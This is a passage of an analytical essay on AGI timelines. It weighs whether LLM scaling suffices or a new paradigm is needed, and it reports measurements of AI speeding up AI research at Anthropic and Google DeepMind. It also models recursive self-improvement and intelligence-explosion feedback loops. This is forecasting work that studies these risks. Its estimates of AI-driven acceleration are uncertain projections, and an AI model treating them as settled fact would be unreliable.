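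How much delay a factor of 300 implies depends on how much hardware the new method needs to reach skilled-human level. If it reaches that level on 300 chips, its developers can gain the whole factor at once by moving it to an existing system with 100,000 chips. If it first reaches that level on the world's largest system, they have to wait for more chips and better algorithms. With computation growing 4x a year and algorithms improving 3.5x a year, a factor of 30 takes about 1.3 years, 300 takes 2.2 years, and 40,000 takes 4 years. Byrnes expects the method to reach skilled-human level on very little hardware, while Greenblatt expects it to need a great deal, so they can predict different delays from the same Go results.

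Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Evolution works by small changes that must each be useful, so the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements. If there are 20, researchers who have found only a few might get an AGI that is very expensive or no better than an unskilled person. Someone replied that engineers also developed the steam engine gradually, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't work at all until the last piece is in. Byrnes takes a similar view. He accepts that early versions will be bad, but expects them to be so much worse than LLMs that nobody outside the field will care.

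The history of LLMs gives each side some support. Byrnes estimates that better core algorithms, not counting the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Training a model to match GPT-2 now costs about $73, 600 times less than in 2019. He suggests this reduction could break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the software to the chips and 8x from better training text. If so, researchers got fairly close to the limit of the basic method early on. A system that learned mostly from its own experience would also not need years of work on better text.

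But this measures efficiency, and AGI also requires new abilities. Byrnes puts reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in a separate category because it is hard to express as a gain in efficiency. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that this kind of training made advanced mathematics and tool use possible, which had been far out of reach for older models. It became important about seven years after the transformer. If the next paradigm also needs an addition of that size, two years from first signs of promise to superintelligence looks much too short.

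Go programs also kept improving after the breakthrough. By 2020, an open-source project called KataGo had cut the computation needed to train a very strong program from scratch by a factor of 40, the robotics researcher Eric Jang says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. That supports Greenblatt's expectation that the first version will be wasteful. However, AlphaGo Zero was already superhuman before KataGo made training more efficient. The first version of a new paradigm could likewise be an AGI even if it needed 40 times more computation than later versions.

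### What could hold it up

Existing data centres may suit a new method badly, because manufacturers designed their chips, and companies bought them, with transformers in mind. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that a gaming card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large tables full of numbers. Brain-like computation is sparse, with most connections idle at any moment, so the same card might run it far more slowly. If a new method used only 1% of the chips' rated speed, the 320,000-fold room for growth would shrink to 3,200-fold, which is still a lot. Engineers can usually improve an early implementation, and Byrnes guesses that tuning a hasty one to its hardware might make it 20 times faster. A method that needed a new kind of chip would take years longer, but researchers are less likely to discover one, because they test their ideas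 on the chips they have.

Experience could be a worse bottleneck than chips. To match 20 years of human learning in two weeks, a system has to learn about 500 times as fast as a person. Byrnes thinks a speed-up of more than a hundredfold is realistic, through faster thinking, many copies learning in parallel and less wasted time. That seems plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can supply the practice. Five hundred robots could also collect nearly 20 years of experience at folding laundry in two weeks, if they pooled what they learned. But running more copies wouldn't reveal a decision's one-year results any sooner. If the new paradigm has to learn to run companies by running them, as Byrnes's test for AGI might require, its first attempts could take years. It could avoid much of this by reading about other people's experience, as human managers do, or by practising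 in simulations accurate enough to learn from.

The leading laboratories may also be slow to switch. Alexander expects them to ignore alternatives for as long as scaling works. If they do, a method found in 2029 could go undeveloped until LLMs stalled in, say, 2033, even if it needed only a year of development. On Byrnes's view this delay would hardly matter, because a small group could finish developing the method on cheap hardware. It would matter a great deal if the method's advantage appeared only at large scale, since the laboratories own most of the computers that could reveal it. But they could test a method on a small share of their chips. Three months on 1,000 chips, one per cent of a 100,000-chip system, would test it at about 3,200 times the scale of the original transformer.

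### A late start and a fast finish

A new paradigm would probably take between several months and several years to reach AGI after a convincing small result. Several months is possible only if the method suits existing chips and can be trained mostly on tasks done on a computer. Five years is quite possible if researchers still have to find several additions to the method, or if nobody will pay for large tests.

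This difference has a large effect on the chance of AGI soon and a small effect on the chance of AGI eventually. Suppose that nobody has found the method yet and that the average wait for it is ten years, with the same chance of discovery every year:

| Development time | AGI within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 59% | 85% |
| 2 years | 26% | 55% | 83% |
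| 5 years | 0% | 39% | 78% |

If a new paradigm took one year to develop into AGI, then AGI in 2036 would come from a method found in 2035. Someone who surveyed the alternatives to LLMs in 2034 would see toy models and disappointing benchmarks, just as they would if AGI were 30 years away. Slow visible progress on new paradigms is therefore only weak evidence that AGI is distant, unless there is some other reason to expect slow development. It isn't evidence that AGI is close either, because research that would never lead to AGI would look much the same.

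If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions will come first and need several years of improvement, people should see new systems doing useful work well before AGI. The absence of such systems would then be a good reason to doubt that AGI from a new paradigm is only a year away. Their absence would rule out very little if Byrnes is right, because he expects the method to look unimpressive until two years before superintelligence, or even until the final training run.

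## Could current models speed up the search for a new paradigm?

If LLMs can never become AGI but can do most AI research, they might find the method they lack, and AGI could arrive soon even though the sceptics were right about LLMs. That would considerably weaken Eggsyntax's claim that short timelines are much less plausible if LLMs have a fundamental limit.

The need for a new paradigm would still be a reason to expect longer timelines if finding one takes the same ability that LLMs lack for AGI. Byrnes thinks LLMs can't form new concepts and then build on them for years, which sounds a lot like what inventing a paradigm requires. If he is right, the limitation that stops LLMs from becoming AGI also stops them from inventing the paradigm that would overcome it. LeCun's objection doesn't imply this, because an AI that can't predict what a dropped plate will do may still be good at designing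 learning algorithms.

LLMs could shorten the wait for a new paradigm by doing only some of the research while people do the rest. Whether they can do enough depends on which parts of research they are good at.

### What researchers do all day

AI researchers write code, run experiments, choose which experiments are worth running and, very occasionally, form a new concept that changes what researchers think to try. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into over sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI admits that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before research speeds up dramatically.

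The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than having ideas, and so far they have been right. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading laboratories now code entirely through AI. That doesn't prove they work faster, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models do speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025.

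AI can now complete some enormous programming projects by itself. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thinks this is partly because such projects are easy to split up and delegate. The commenter expects worse results on work that a giant team couldn't do if each member knew little about the whole. Developing a new learning method may well be that kind of work.

### Six days on someone else's question

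Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of the other three kinds of work, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper had been published, so the AI agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

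The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents' main problem doesn't seem to have been a shortage of ideas. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after trials on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers told them about many of the faults human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

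Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, relies on only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the work. The study also had no human comparison, and the original researchers had spent months on their questions, though a person short of time would hardly have handed in a bad paper early. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Both models are now out of date.

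Other tests of judgement support the same conclusion. Owen (2026) answers "No" to the question in his title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. In the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed evaluations, but METR's staff had no use for any of them.

The team behind the NeurIPS test disagrees about the cause. Some members think the agents lack creativity, and others think they fixed on an early view and couldn't make use of criticism. The second problem would be much easier to work around. A laboratory could start a hundred agents separately, so that they don't all fix on the same view, or restart an agent that has stopped making progress.

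We have the least evidence about whether models can form new concepts. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on his experiments with automated research, in which the agents made real but not groundbreaking improvements, such as adjusting constants or even changing the random seed. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are far more impressive, but mathematicians had already written down the statements to be proved.

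### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In August 2026, METR began an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use.

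The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

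Much of the evidence for this comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

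METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check this estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

Anthropic is more cautious about what has already happened. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. The company said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones.

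### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

A month before METR's report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's news article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

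In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then Google DeepMind's chief, said that AI helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Anthropic may have better models for this work than Google, or may have reorganised its research around them earlier. Their measurements also differ, and benchmark scores can rise faster even if the whole process, from an idea to a finished model, doesn't speed up as much. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because Google's own index showed no acceleration either.

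The report and the interview are easier to reconcile with each other. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace. Suppose the same progress takes 1.5 times as much research effort each year, while the human staff grows only 1.2-fold. AI then has to multiply the staff's effort by a further 1.25 every year. Progress would slow down without AI, so Kavukcuoglu's statement that it is a major factor and his company's finding of no acceleration could both be true.

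Things may also have changed in the weeks between the safety report and the interview. A company also has more reason to be modest about a speed-up in a safety report than in an interview, because reporting a large one could oblige it to take more precautions.

### The slowest part

Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks to limit the effect of AI on research, and refer to Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If one kind of work takes up a share *f* of the total time, and AI makes it *s* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

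1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes half of research time and becomes instant, research at most doubles in speed. If waiting for experiments takes 80% of the time, making everything else instant makes research only 25% faster.

The waiting isn't fixed, however, because better judgement can reduce the number of experiments a researcher needs. Here is the same calculation with AI halving that number:

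| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | All other work becomes instant | Half as many experiments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25x | 1.67x | 2.5x |
| 50% | 2x | 1.33x | 4x |
| 20% | 5x | 1.11x | 10x |

Where experiments are slow, choosing them moderately better would speed up research more than infinitely fast coding would. But the agents in the NeurIPS test were bad at choosing experiments.

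Cotra uses METR's finding to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. AI speeds up only the algorithmic part of effective compute, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and computation matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling progress requires labour to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's final guess is that labour must speed up by a factor of about 10, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12, but METR's earlier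 trials give good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity.

The square root is a generous assumption because it sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress. Under Amdahl's law, if unavoidable waiting took up more than a third of the time, no amount of extra labour could make algorithms improve three times as fast. So if Cotra's figures are right, either Anthropic's researchers never spent much of their time waiting, or AI is already reducing the number or size of the experiments they need.

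According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted this part of the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably point out that people tend not to recognise a bottleneck until it starts to slow them down. Few people worried about powering data centres before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

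### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but denies that this will lead to runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. In September he also saw no sign of acceleration.

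In a simple model of this loop, each unit of progress that people make lets AI add *r* more units, which then let it add *r*² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *r*) units. If *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to reach that point, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI adds only 11–25% to what people would have achieved without it.

METR's report came out six weeks later and is the best reply to Naam so far. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, which requires an *r* of about 0.4. On those figures, the loop is two to four times stronger than Naam thought, but still far too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's progress could therefore have doubled in speed without leading to an explosion.

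That is not very reassuring if *r* is rising. It was presumably close to zero a few years ago, and each new model may raise it, though harder problems would lower it. One year of data isn't enough to show which effect will be larger. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives him some theoretical support. It shows that growth can shoot up towards infinity only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. That would be hard while each loop includes weeks or months of training a new model, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

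Naam's argument matters much less to the search for a new paradigm than to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because AI doesn't need to improve itself indefinitely to help someone find one good idea.

### Research tool or researcher?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search for a new paradigm only in the way that other tools have, such as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He adds that he might not care much if he were wrong, because he is mainly worried about what happens after the new paradigm arrives. That makes sense for his purposes, but how much LLMs speed up the search matters a great deal for forecasting when the paradigm will arrive.

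Byrnes's 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a reason to think the recent speed-up is irrelevant to the search for a new paradigm. It starts from three estimates, which agree surprisingly well, that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every six to eight months. But Byrnes attributes rather little of this to better core learning algorithms. If AI is mostly speeding up other work, such as improving training text, it may not be bringing a different learning algorithm any closer.

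A commenter on the original version of the post replied that reasoning training should count as real algorithmic progress, because a much smaller model with it can match a larger one without it. This is a good point about the history of LLMs, but people invented reasoning training, so their argument doesn't show that an LLM could come up with the next equally important idea.

The comparison of LLMs with Google looks weaker than it did in 2025. No search engine has made a crucial suggestion for a proof like that of the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did in 2026, or proposed research directions that impressed the people who had spent months on the question. But LLMs could be far more capable than a search engine and still leave the hardest part to people.

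Byrnes expects the search to consist mostly of experiments on toy models that take little compute. LLMs could also speed up that kind of search, because researchers should spend little of their time waiting for computers. Suppose they spend 40% of their time coding, 40% thinking and 20% waiting. Instant coding would then make them 1.67 times as fast, even if AI didn't help with the thinking. But Byrnes might say that the people most likely to succeed spend nearly all of their time thinking.

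### Faster at what?

The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore some evidence, though not very strong, that people will find a new paradigm sooner. Research on LLMs usually has a number to improve, such as a benchmark score or the cost of training, and AI does best when it has one. A new paradigm will probably score worse than LLMs at first, so an agent whose goal is to raise the score would discard it.

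The agents in the NeurIPS test gave up promising directions after trying them on poor data, a habit that would hinder the search for a new paradigm. It would be especially harmful if the new method's advantage appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer.

AI could make up for poor judgement by trying many more ideas. Suppose one in a hundred of a good researcher's ideas works, and only one in a thousand of an AI's, but the AI can test fifty times as many. It would find working ideas five times as often as the researcher. But if it also wrongly rejects nine out of ten of the ideas that work, it would find them only half as often as the researcher. Recognising a good result therefore matters as much here as thinking of a good idea. People could check the rejected ideas, but there would be about fifty times as many as a researcher tests, so checking would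 become the bottleneck.

The few researchers who work on alternatives to LLMs can pay to use a good model, but a small group would get much less of a speed-up than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computation than outsiders do, and that their best models are unreleased. The leading laboratories could use their own agents to explore alternatives, but they have less reason to while AI is improving LLMs this quickly.

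If finding a new paradigm would take ten years on average without any speed-up, the chance of finding one within five years is 39%. Speeding up the search 1.25-fold raises that chance to 46%, and doubling its speed raises it to 63%. The tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers for Anthropic's researchers would raise it to 99%. METR's figures cover one company's progress on LLMs, and nobody has made a comparable measurement for people trying to replace LLMs.

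## How do the two cases combine into one forecast?

Nobody knows whether scaling is enough to reach AGI, so a forecast has to average over both possibilities. Let p be the probability that scaling is enough. Let S be the chance that AGI arrives by a given date if scaling is enough, and N the chance that it arrives by the same date if a new paradigm is needed. The overall chance is

P = pS + (1 − p)N

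which is the same as N + p(S − N). When a forecaster changes p, the forecast moves by the change in p multiplied by the gap between S and N. Raising p by 0.1 adds three percentage points if the gap is 30 points, and nothing if there is no gap. Whether LLMs can reach AGI is therefore a crux for timelines only where the gap is wide.

### Worked cases

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 55% chance of arriving within five years if scaling is enough. If a new paradigm is needed, suppose that the wait for it follows Lindy's law, that the last comparable advance was nine years ago, and that developing the new method takes two years. AGI within five years then requires a discovery within three years, which has a 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, chance of happening.

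Someone who sets p at 0.8 gets a probability of AGI within five years of 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 25%, or 49%. A sceptic who sets p at 0.2 gets 31%. They disagree strongly about LLMs, but even the sceptic has to plan for AGI arriving in that time.

The disagreement matters much more if a discovery can't produce results in time, perhaps because development takes at least five years. N is then zero, and the two forecasts are 44% and 11%. Eggsyntax claims that a fundamental limit makes short timelines much less plausible, which fits this case well but the previous one only moderately.

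Scaling could also be enough but very slow. If it has only a 10% chance of producing AGI within five years, a new paradigm would probably come first:

| Chance if scaling is enough (S) | Chance if a new paradigm is needed (N) | Forecast at p = 0.8 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| 55% | 0% | 44% | 28% | 11% |
| 10% | 25% | 13% | 18% | 22% |

In the last row, the person with more faith in LLMs expects AGI later. That can't be quite right, because researchers could still find a better method even if LLMs would have reached AGI eventually.

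Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten, in effect, that the gap is small, but his own numbers imply that it is at least 25 points. He gives a new paradigm only a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, while people who expect LLMs to reach AGI in that period presumably mean that it is more likely than not. This is before allowing any time to develop the new method. A gap of this size means that p still matters, though his conclusion that nobody should relax still holds.

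The gap also depends on the date. If the 55% comes from a constant yearly chance, it grows to 80% within ten years and 96% within twenty. The Lindy wait plus two years of development gives 47% and 67% over the same periods, so the gap stays at around 30 points for two decades. If discovery instead has a constant yearly chance and an average wait of ten years, the gap shrinks to 25 points after ten years and 13 after twenty. So p matters even for distant dates to someone who thinks a missing idea could easily take half a century to find.

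### When both routes are open

The formula treats the two cases as separate, but a new paradigm could arrive first even if scaling would have been enough. S should therefore include AGI by either route. In the slow case, the chance that neither route succeeds within five years is 0.9 × 0.75, so S rises from 10% to about 33%. The forecasts become 31% at p = 0.8 and 27% at p = 0.2, which removes the reversal and nearly all of the disagreement.

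The same correction would raise the 55% to 66%, which is probably too high. Laboratories have little reason to pursue alternatives while LLMs keep improving, so a new paradigm is less likely to appear in the next few years if scaling is working. Some forecasters have also already counted part of the chance of a new paradigm, because extrapolating effective compute assumes a steady supply of better algorithms, and some of those might qualify as one.

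AI help with research complicates the formula more because it affects both cases. If it doubled the speed of all research, five years of scaling would bring ten years of progress, raising S from 55% to 80%. Three years of searching for a new paradigm would count as six, raising N from 25% to 40%. The forecast would then rise to 72% at p = 0.8 and 48% at p = 0.2.

However, N applies only if LLMs have a fundamental limit. If that limit also stops them from helping with the search, N would stay at 25% and the gap would widen to 55 points.

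A forecaster therefore can't estimate p, S and N separately and multiply them at the end. Good evidence that LLMs can do original research should raise all three, because a fundamental limit would be less likely and the LLMs' research would speed up both scaling and, if there is a limit after all, the search for an alternative.

### Five years without AGI

If AGI has not arrived after five years, that is evidence against whichever case made it more likely to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the new value of p is

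p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)(1 − N)]

With S at 55% and N at 25%, p falls from 0.70 to 0.315/0.54, or about 0.58. The forecaster is less confident that scaling is enough, but still thinks it more likely than not.

Five years without AGI should lower a forecaster's confidence in scaling more if they expected it to work quickly. Someone who started at 0.70 and gave scaling alone a 90% chance of producing AGI in that time should fall to 0.24. Someone who also started at 0.70 but expected scaling to work slowly, and gave it only a 10% chance, should rise to 0.74, because a new paradigm would have been the likelier source of an early AGI.

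The fall from 0.70 to 0.58 also hides most of what the forecaster has learned. The 55% could be an average over two possibilities, with even odds that scaling is fast (a 90% chance within five years) or slow (20%):

| Possibility | Probability at the start | After five years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough and fast | 35% | 6% |
| Scaling is enough but slow | 35% | 52% |
| A new paradigm is needed | 30% | 42% |

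Fast scaling is almost ruled out, and most of its probability has moved to slow scaling. If each kind of scaling keeps the same yearly chance of producing AGI, the forecast chance of AGI in the following five years is 28%, compared with 46% for the first five. So a forecaster can come to expect AGI much later without becoming much more sceptical about LLMs.

Forecasters can update whenever an expected advance fails to appear, without waiting for five years to pass. In August 2025, Greenblatt described lowering his forecast for full automation of AI research, which is not the same as AGI. At the start of that year, he had put the chance of full automation at about 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a sudden jump. No jump came, so he cut the two figures to about 15% and 45%.

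The probability assigned to the first four years fell by ten points, and the probability assigned to the next four rose by five. A forecast should change this way when the forecaster becomes less confident in fast scaling but keeps roughly the same view of whether scaling works. Greenblatt even saw a case for raising the 2033 figure, since another year on the same trend made the trend easier to trust.

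Such an update can also go out of date quickly. He made the cut partly because he thought models were unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That would require time horizons to double every 96 days, and he expected them to double about every 170 days. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is much closer to the required pace than to the one he expected.

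### Published values of p

Few people publish a probability that scaling is enough, and the published probabilities are for different claims. Eggsyntax has given the most complete series of estimates.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggsyntax | June 2024 | The current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, improves until it can do original AI research | 65% |
| Eggsyntax | November 2024 | The same | 80% |
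| Eggsyntax | Later | LLMs contribute meaningfully to AI research, if progress continues as expected | 85% |
| Eggsyntax | Later | LLMs reach AGI, on the same condition | 80% |
| Ruthenis | 2025 | LLMs already are AGI or will become it | 15% |

In a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax heavily qualified the 65%, saying that the claim was too vague to score and that neither side of a bet at those odds looked attractive. The rise to 80% in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* is easier to interpret, because the wording stayed the same and only the evidence changed. After o1-preview, eggsyntax had trouble seeing any very plausible obstacle.

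The later 80% in *General Reasoning in LLMs* is a considerably bolder claim than the earlier 80%, because original AI research is one job, while AGI, as eggsyntax defines it, covers the large majority of cognitive tasks. It is also conditional on developers not running out of data or facing unexpected shortages of computing power. A shortage of computing power would mostly delay AGI, so it belongs in S. Running out of data might stop LLMs from ever reaching AGI, in which case it belongs in p. A 15% chance of that would reduce the 80% to 68%.

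The two later figures are also surprisingly close. An LLM that reaches AGI can surely contribute to AI research, so the figures imply that if LLMs can contribute meaningfully, they have a 94% chance (80/85) of reaching AGI. LLMs arguably already contribute that much, if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. But 94% is hard to defend, because a system can be very useful to researchers and still lack something important. AI agents, for example, still abandon good research ideas after poor tests.

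Ruthenis's 15% is closer to the opposite end, and Byrnes gives no number but is presumably lower. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling current approaches would yield AGI, but this doesn't supply a value of p, because a respondent who said "unlikely" could have meant 40% or 1%.

With the illustrative S of 55% and N of 25%, eggsyntax's 80% gives a five-year forecast of 49% and Ruthenis's 15% gives about 30%, a difference of about 20 points. Eggsyntax's rise from 65% to 80% adds less than five points with these values, or about eight if a new paradigm can't produce results within five years. That is a small change, given that the evidence behind it overturned the three strongest arguments in the original post. It suggests that large swings in forecasts have other causes.

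### How forecasts swung

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, has one of the longest records. About 1,900 forecasters have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 or earlier | April 2030 | 5 years or slightly more |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6½ years |
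| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | almost 8 years |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 years |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ years |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | about 4 years |

The figures for the start of 2025 and January 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, and the October figure comes from the page of Barnett, who wrote the question. Longterm Wiki saved the page in late February 2026 and again 17 days later, by which time the median had moved seven months closer. The latest figure comes from Metaculus, which gives a 25% chance that general AI arrives by March 2028 and a 25% chance that it arrives after October 2036.

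Despite this movement, the crowd's median forecast is now only seven months later than the April 2030 date in the first row.

It is hard to produce swings this large by changing p alone. With the illustrative numbers and p at 0.7, the five-year forecast is 46%. If the forecaster became certain that scaling was enough, the forecast would rise only to 55%. If the forecaster instead kept p at 0.7 but expected progress by scaling to be twice as fast, S would rise to 80% and the forecast to 63%.

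Forecasts got shorter in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and o3, and this time a change in p was probably part of the reason. Eggsyntax's update is a clear example. Reasoning training also gave developers something new to scale, so even people who had never doubted LLMs had reason to expect faster progress.

Forecasts got longer again over the rest of 2025, for mixed reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, a senior employee at an AI company lengthened his timeline because skills learned on checkable problems had not carried over to messy ones. He had seen such transfer as one plausible route to very rapid progress, so he may have lowered p or only given up on the fastest version of scaling. The cost of longer thinking and the inefficiency of reinforcement learning were arguments about speed. So was a correction by the *AI 2027* forecasters, who added one to two years because they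 had not properly allowed for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out. Patel's complaint about continual learning was the main argument that bore directly on p, though it was more an old problem that had become noticeable than new evidence.

Forecasts shortened sharply in 2026, mostly without new evidence about p. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Rob Wiblin says that the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning and world models, had seen "literally no progress as far as I could tell". He says scaling and reinforcement learning had simply made models reliable enough to be worth using as agents.

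Wiblin lists five developments that changed his mind, all mainly about speed, cost or demand. Useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research. A very large new model also brought progress forward by about three months, and longer thinking was cheaper than he had feared.

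Models were still bad at messy real-world work. This was the only item that favored a longer timeline, and it is the most relevant to p. An AI that managed a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin concedes that most new cafés fail too. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year.

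The AI Futures Project's reasons for shortening its forecasts in April follow the same pattern, and none of them concerns whether LLMs have a fundamental limit. It cited new data, a faster doubling time for METR's time horizons and, in Kokotajlo's case, a lower threshold for the Automated Coder. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower threshold accounts for about six months of that, perhaps a third of the change, and the rest came from faster progress.

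In November 2026, the group shortened its forecasts again after METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed this finding in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, but objects to this use of it. The finding shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that automated researchers would quickly produce systems that outdo experts at everything else, which may depend on collecting data outside AI research. It therefore gives someone who already expected progress to stall before that point no new evidence about whether it will.

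In the formula, METR's report raises S and barely changes p. It should also raise N somewhat, since faster research may help people find an alternative. Tadepalli's objection is therefore less comforting to someone who expects a new paradigm than to someone who expects data collection to be slow whatever the method.

### Beliefs about a steady trend

Progress was much steadier than the forecasts. Epoch AI's capability index has risen at about the same rate since September 2024, while forecasters grew pessimistic in 2025 and excited in 2026. They were mostly changing their minds about whether that rate would last.

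Todd describes this happening in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or fall back, so he often predicted something halfway between, but the faster trend continued. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. By late 2025 he had corrected the mistake, and he says his forecasts improved.

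Mood also contributed. In its February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours suggested that opinion had swung from urgency in early 2025 to calm in October and back again, and that these swings were larger than the underlying changes in AI.

N has changed as well. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, as observing that Marcus and LeCun used to think human-level AI was decades away, if it was coming at all, and now think it is probably about ten years away. Both still doubt that LLMs will get there, so their p remains low, but they have become much more optimistic about the alternatives, or about how soon somebody will find them.

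### Definitions

Metaculus also has a forecast for "weakly general" AI, a lower bar. The median date was August 2027 in October 2025 and September 2027 in the second half of 2026. So the forecast for general AI moved three years earlier, while the forecast for the weaker milestone did not move earlier. If forecasters had decided that all progress was faster, both dates should have moved earlier.

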